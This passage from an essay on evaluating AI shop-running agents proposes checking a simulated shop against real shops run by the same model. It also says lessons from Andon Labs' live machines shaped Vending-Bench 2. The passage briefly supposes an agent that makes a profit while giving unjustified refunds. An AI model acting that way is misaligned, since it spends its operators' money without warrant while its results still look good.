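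A better test would build the simulation from a real shop's sales records. The same model, with the same tools and instructions, would run the simulated shop and several real ones for the same number of months, while people and a simple ordering rule ran other shops. Researchers would publish their predictions before the shops opened. They would need to predict more than profit, because a shop can make money while its agent gives unjustified refunds.

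At present, most of the lessons seem to pass from live deployments to simulations. Futurism quotes Andon Labs as saying it based the added difficulties in Vending-Bench 2 on what had happened to its live machines. Developers could add dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries to the simulation once they knew about these problems.
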